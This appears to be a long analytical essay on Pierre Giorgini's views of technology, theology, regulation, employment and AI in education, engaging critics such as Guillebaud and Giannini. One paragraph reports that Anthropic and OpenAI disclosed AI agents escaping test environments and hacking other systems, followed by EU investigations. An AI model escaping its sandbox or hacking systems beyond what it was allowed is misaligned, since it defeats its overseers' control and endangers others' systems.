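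The warning and the questions can conflict. If a corrected version of the hospital program found the neediest patients more reliably than doctors do, it would do better on the question of justice, but using it would still delegate a decision about people's lives. One reasonable solution is to let the program rank patients while a named person answers for the policy, hears appeals and can suspend it. This keeps people responsible without requiring them to make every decision, and Giorgini and Magnin's framework doesn't seem to rule it out.

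Giorgini therefore shares most of his moral principles with the Church. He and Magnin mainly add an argument about knowledge. Believers and scientists have often discussed God as the first cause. Giorgini and Magnin think the God of the Bible is more than that, and they ask whether the move from causes to correlations opens a new stage in the relation between theology and technoscience. Teilhard's hopeful view of a humanity that grows together also gives their book a different tone from the Vatican's warnings about idols.

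### Whether a theological ethics can bind a plural society

A citizen who does not believe in God has no reason to accept a rule because it follows from the Covenant. A minister who defended a law on algorithms that way would persuade few people in France, where church and state have been separate since 1905. Giorgini and Magnin reply in their preface that Western societies have "secularised" the Christian view of the person into an agnostic humanism, so their approach will probably interest readers outside the Christian world as well. Dos Anjos adds that their choice of creation theology excludes nobody, and that people of other faiths or none could adopt and enrich it.

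This reply works only as a modest one. It gives non-believers a reason to read the book, but people can accept an idea without accepting the beliefs it came from. Astronomers inherited a good deal from astrologers but do not have to agree with them. Secular humanists who already accept human dignity can argue from it directly. The reply also covers only the West, while many of the people who build and use AI live in countries like China and India, whose ideas about the person have other sources.

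People can agree on a principle for different reasons, which the American philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". A Christian and an atheist could therefore write the rules for the hospital program together. Giannini, who teaches the ethics of AI in Naples, for example, rejects the encyclical's foundation and holds that dignity emerges from biology, language and history, not from grace. Yet he agrees with Leo that AI is not neutral and that power over it is too concentrated. He also wants institutions to establish who decides, who answers for the decision, who can correct it and who can appeal.

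Giorgini and Magnin would probably find it harder to agree with Giannini about changing human beings. Giannini sees humanity as an open process that has always mixed with its tools, and he criticises Leo for treating human life as sacred, fixed and in need of guarding. Giorgini and Magnin are closer to him here than might be expected, because they see people as co-creators in an unfinished creation, who are not fixed either. But they need some limit on what people may make of themselves, and they base it on a dignity that comes from God. Giannini would have to base that limit on human history, in which people have often denied that others had dignity.

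## Who should steer technology, and what schools should teach

After Giorgini's talk in 2014, audience members asked him who should regulate the changes he had described. One was worried about value added tax (VAT), the sales tax that is France's largest source of tax revenue. If people lend, swap and share instead of buying, the state collects less VAT and has less to redistribute, so the questioner asked what the state's role would then be.

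In his debate with Guillebaud, Giorgini replied that modern societies work by delegation. People pay, through taxes and prices, for state institutions and markets to produce goods and services for them. As a young engineer he had felt that he was helping to create something of value to everyone, but he thought people were losing that feeling. He said households were taking back part of what they had delegated, and local groups were finding ways to live well through hard times. He expected a new balance between these groups and taxation. The state would keep its sovereign (*régalien*) role in essential matters such as justice, policing and defence. Otherwise, he said, it should "accompany" what emerges from citizens rather than "descend" on them.

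This doesn't answer the question about tax. Suppose a mechanic repairs a lawyer's car and the lawyer handles the mechanic's divorce. Each would normally have charged 500 euros plus 20% VAT. If neither declares the swap, the state loses 200 euros in VAT. The mechanic and the lawyer both gain, but someone who lives on benefits needs the tax they didn't pay and may have no skill to swap. Giorgini granted in his talk that intermediaries protect the most vulnerable people, and the tax office is one such intermediary.

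### The student who searched with Google

Another questioner asked what people could do beyond being indignant, and how to get proposals for regulation accepted. Giorgini recalled a young man who had asked him what to do about Google and thought that Europe and the government had to act. When Giorgini asked which search engine he used, the young man said Google. For Giorgini, the key question was whether people would "grow in conscience" and realise that their daily acts carry "a part of the universal". He thought meshed cooperation, his network of equals, pushes people towards this because it connects them so closely. He added that people should also keep voting.

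The story proves less than it seems to. A driver can want a lower speed limit and still keep up with the traffic, because slowing down alone would make her late without making the road much safer. The student was in a similar position. If he had left Google, he would have lost some convenience and made no measurable difference to a company with more than a billion users, whereas a law would have bound Google whatever search engine he used.

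A few minutes later, Giorgini himself made an argument that defends the student. Guillebaud had recommended the fable of the hummingbird, popularised in France by the farmer and writer Pierre Rabhi, in which a small bird carries drops of water to a forest fire to do its part. Giorgini agreed, and criticised the idea that people may act only if all their conduct is consistent, which leads someone who still owns a car to conclude that he can do nothing. By Giorgini's reasoning, the student could search with Google and still campaign for European rules.

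Consumers' daily choices sometimes change what companies do. Shoppers who object to caged hens can check the code on an egg, pay a little more for a different box, and expect supermarkets to notice. But patients do not choose the software their hospital uses, and some of the most serious faults in AI occur before there is a product to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Customers could not have foreseen this, and cancelling a subscription afterwards would not have told them whether the companies had fixed the problem.

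A public authority can do more. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models probably matters more than the fines, because it gives the Commission information that no customer has.

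Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report (December 2026), wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission's powers may not cover this kind of testing, because some lawyers argue that it falls under the Act's research exemption, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

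Conscience still matters to a law like this one, because legislators need voters who want the law and inspectors depend on employees willing to tell them what happened. But individual users, even if nearly all are conscientious, cannot govern a handful of very large AI companies.

### Guillebaud's objections

Guillebaud called his disagreement with Giorgini "fraternal". He had helped write the *Manifeste convivialiste* (2013), a statement by about fifty researchers from some twenty countries. Giorgini's first book praises the manifesto, but Guillebaud thought its positions were radically different from Giorgini's and wondered whether Giorgini had read it properly. He also thought Giorgini was much fonder of technology than Giorgini admitted.

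He complained mainly that Giorgini starts from concrete cases and leaves out power, domination and violence. He counted at least five simultaneous upheavals: geopolitical, economic, digital, genetic and ecological. The economic one bears directly on regulation because, in his view, globalisation had put part of the economy beyond the reach of democratic debate. He also criticised Giorgini for mentioning the 2002 American report on converging technologies without saying what had come of it. He meant the "singularity", the idea that machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform human life, and the prophets who expect technology to solve every human problem. By his account, when someone asked the roboticist Hans Moravec what would happen to everyone else if Moravec could produce 100,000 augmented humans, he replied that the dinosaurs had disappeared too.

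Giorgini answered that he was pushing for a "virulent" denunciation of transhumanism, the movement to remake human beings through technology. The contents of *La révolution contributive* show that he later gave a section to what he calls the "antinomy" of artificial intelligence and the singularity. But this answers only part of the objection, because a company can gain a great deal of power over people even if none of its managers believe in the singularity. Giorgini came closest to addressing that power when he conceded that meshed cooperation is also a risk in the hands of "big data". If thousands of people exchange messages as equals on one company's platform, that company can still change the rules for all of them.

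Guillebaud's other objection was that Giorgini accepted "letting go" (*lâcher prise*) too easily. He compared letting go to the view of the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, who, by Guillebaud's account, wanted people to stop trying to think through technological research and let it run. Technology would then become what Ellul called a process without a subject. Guillebaud wanted scientists to stay critical of science, modest about what it can explain, and independent of rulers and money. He thought investors' hopes of a return now determined which large programmes went ahead.

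Giorgini said he had taken the phrase from management. He had seen the damage managers do when they prescribe everything in advance and treat people as tools. He told them to let go, by which he meant exercising a different kind of control rather than allowing everything to happen. He admitted that the work of defining this new control had barely begun.

This reply is reasonable for managers. Suppose the head of a telephone company's repair service stops telling technicians in what order to visit customers. She still sees how long repairs take and can step in if customers wait for weeks, so she has given up control over the method but kept her information and authority. Citizens have neither information about an AI company nor authority over it, so they would keep nothing if they let go in the same way. Giorgini's idea therefore needs an institution that holds both on their behalf. The AI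 Act is roughly an attempt to create one, since companies still design their own models but the Commission can examine the results and keep a model off the market. In this respect, the Act is more compatible with letting go than Giorgini's warning about a state that "descends" on citizens might suggest.

Guillebaud's principle was that society should choose which techniques it wants, rather than let technology determine what kind of society people have. But he did not describe how a society would decide this either, and both speakers ended up relying on admirable individuals. When the audience asked for something concrete, Guillebaud offered the hummingbird and the example of Gaël Giraud, a mathematician who had left investment banking, become a priest and used his knowledge of the financial system to criticise it.

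### Less confidence in conscience by 2021

In the introduction to *La révolution contributive*, Giorgini wrote that one of the internet's unfulfilled promises was a growth in conscience about the common good. He now feared that anonymous exchanges on social networks were damaging people's ability to argue honestly. He also wrote that it had become hard to refuse a technology. Nobody had depended on telecommunications networks two centuries earlier, but he thought a general failure of these networks would now cause millions of deaths.

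He still hoped for a more frugal technology, but he said this would require a *collective* capacity to decide which parts of life people want to protect from technical treatment. He then quoted the Belgian social scientist Paul Jorion, who considers this impossible in a market economy where individual behaviour is the only ethical regulation, because technological, economic and state powers dominate that behaviour. Jorion's view nearly refutes the story about the student. If he is right, the student's use of Google was partly an effect of Google's power, and pointing it out to him would do little to reduce that power.

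Later in the book, Giorgini discusses common goods and, rather than turning to stronger government in response, moves "from the collectivity to the community". He also asks whether such communities are fair or efficient. Good evidence shows that communities can sometimes govern what they share. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations, and found that the lasting ones tended to have clear membership, monitoring and penalties. Unlike farmers on a canal, who can see when someone is taking too much water, users of an AI model cannot see how a company trained it or what happened in its tests.

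Communities could still help steer technology if the state gave them the means. For instance, ten hospitals that use the same diagnostic program could pool their records of its mistakes and learn which kinds of patients it misdiagnoses much sooner than any one hospital could alone. A law could require the developer to allow this and to answer the hospitals' questions. This would be one way for the state to "accompany" citizens, but it would take more compulsion than Giorgini's phrase suggests.

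### What work he expected to remain

Giorgini begins his forecasts about jobs with a history of what has made people useful. In 2014 he said that for three million years people were useful for their strength and skill. They multiplied their strength by taming animals about 10,000 years ago, and later with steam, engines and electricity, and then robots took over much of the skill. People came to be valued for ingenuity and intelligence, and blue-collar workers fell from 70% of employees at the end of the Second World War to 20%. Schools made the same shift. Thirty or forty years before he spoke, future engineers began with a certificate as a fitter, a trade that involves shaping and assembling metal parts by hand. By 2014, he thought, schools selected almost entirely for logic, analysis and skill with numbers.

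He expected machines to take over this analytic work next, and to write newspaper articles and perhaps novels and sitcom scripts. He also expected a productivity shock "without precedent" in services. People would then be valuable mainly for their creativity and their ability to communicate with someone different from themselves. He supported this with a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. By his account, the study put the creative economy, broadly defined, at 27% of Europe's gross national product and its growth at 5 to 7% a year.

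The first part was a good forecast for 2014. AI now writes articles and computer code and does a large share of the analysis he had in mind. The second part does not follow from the first. Novels and sitcoms are creative work, so his list of what machines might do already included some of what he expected people to keep. The OECD's figures do not support the second part either, because they measure how much creative work customers pay for, not whether people or machines will do it.

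Recent evidence on jobs does not fit Giorgini's argument well. Goldman Sachs believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Marketing and graphic design are creative work, and customer service involves constant contact with strangers. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. For now, AI has raised demand for some of the manual skills that Giorgini placed at the beginning of his history.

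The job losses are still small compared with the American labour force of about 170 million. Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, and some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But these figures provide no evidence that creativity protects workers from losing their jobs to AI.

A narrower version of his forecast is more plausible. Some jobs may stay with people because others want a person there, even if a machine could do the task. Most mourners would probably rather have a human lead a funeral, and two neighbours in a dispute may accept a compromise from a mediator they have both met. This depends on what people want from one another, which may change.

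When someone asked whether the transition would lead to a world without employment, Giorgini questioned the word "employment". He said he knew very poor people who helped at the Restos du cœur, a French food charity, but whom society did not recognise as creators of value. This point is better than his forecast because it holds whatever machines can do, but it leaves open who would pay these people. If paid work shrinks and unpaid exchange grows, the tax problem raised at the start of the debate gets worse just as more people need support.

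### Learning to think when a machine can do the exercise

Giorgini was already asking in 2014 why engineers still learned numerical calculation when software did it for them, and he thought digital tools were weakening the link between learning something and remembering it. According to Rifkin's preface to the 2021 book, as rector he encouraged students to volunteer and to work with local businesses and charities, which gave them practice in dealing with people unlike themselves.

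He returned to the subject in *Intelligence artificielle et éducation*, his 2025 book with Antoine Blondelle and Patrick Scauflaire. The three begin by granting that nobody can deny what AI contributes. They think it is revolutionising civilisation, and even what it is to be human, and that this produces a "techno-fascination". The word is milder than "technolatry", Giorgini's 2021 term for the worship of technology. People fascinated by a tool may be right that it is impressive but still forget to ask what it is for.

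The book's subtitle, *Un double défi* ("a double challenge"), refers first to teaching students how to think and how to act (*savoir penser* and *savoir agir*), and second to using AI well in teaching. The first challenge may require new aims for education as well as new methods. For the second, AI could be used for tasks such as research, simulation, experiments, creative work and following each learner's progress. Giorgini and colleagues want education to remain a process of "humanisation and emancipation".

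The best available evidence supports their concern about thinking. Researchers at Stanford reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that could test cause and effect, as Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). The rest could not separate the effect of AI from other differences, such as those between students who choose to use it and students who don't. In the 52, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them. But neither use helped consistently, so teachers have no good reason yet to expect an AI tutor to improve results.

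The difference between practice and finished work also gives an answer to Giorgini's question about engineers. Suppose software gives 1.5 tonnes as the weight of the crowd that a footbridge 20 metres long and 2 metres wide must carry. An engineer who has done such sums knows that five people can stand on each square metre. The bridge can therefore hold 200 people, who at 75 kilograms each weigh 15 tonnes, ten times the software's figure. She will never calculate faster than the software, but her training lets her see when it is wrong, as a doctor must with a diagnostic program. Schools therefore have a reason to keep teaching some skills that machines have mastered, and "knowing how to think" probably includes many of them.

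Teachers cannot protect this practice just by keeping AI out of the classroom. *Sortir de la clandestinité*, a report by CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital technology, describes massive use of AI by pupils outside class, most of it hidden. A teacher who sets an essay as homework often does not know whether it reflects the pupil's own thinking. She could ask the pupil to defend the essay aloud, or to write another one in class a few weeks later.

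Jean-Claude Planque, a senior lecturer at the public University of Lille, has made a more definite proposal for universities. According to CRIStAL's *The fundamentals of artificial intelligence must be taught to students in all disciplines* (2025), a notice from his research laboratory, he thinks it is out of date to ask whether using AI is justified, and he wants students in every discipline to learn its fundamentals from their first year, with a critical eye. This would help, but only up to a point. A history student who knows that a language model produces likely sequences of words will understand why it can fluently give a false date, but she still needs to know some history to notice that the date is false.

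### A tutor for each student

The second challenge conflicts with Giorgini's own reforms as rector, because students with a personal AI tutor have much less need to teach one another. In *L'École et l'éducation face à l'intelligence artificielle*, the French education specialist Philippe Meirieu describes a machine that adapts to a pupil's level and interests, comments on her progress and is available at any hour. He observes that it seems to solve all the school's problems by finally separating instruction from socialisation. He also places AI in a much older argument about storing memory outside the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus objects that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of knowledge.

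A pupil who doesn't understand fractions might well learn them faster from an AI tutor than from a classmate, but the classmate would miss the chance to find out what she had misunderstood and try another explanation. If Giorgini is right that dealing with people different from oneself is worth learning, a school that moves all instruction to AI tutors gives up one of its main ways to teach it. Teachers could compromise by using AI for individual practice and keeping lessons for discussion and joint projects. The Stanford findings do not show whether this would work better.

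Emancipation is harder to test than skill in mathematics, but it should at least mean that students come to need less help. A good tutor, human or not, gives fewer hints as a pupil improves, while a company that earns money from use has some reason to prefer a pupil who keeps coming back. Giorgini and colleagues include profiling of how students learn among AI's uses, and such a profile could be used to make a pupil more independent or to keep her using the product. The student in Giorgini's story could at least have changed his search engine, but a child of ten usually has to use the tutor that her school has bought. The school or the ministry therefore has to find out what the company does with her profile, and whether she can still do fractions without the tutor.
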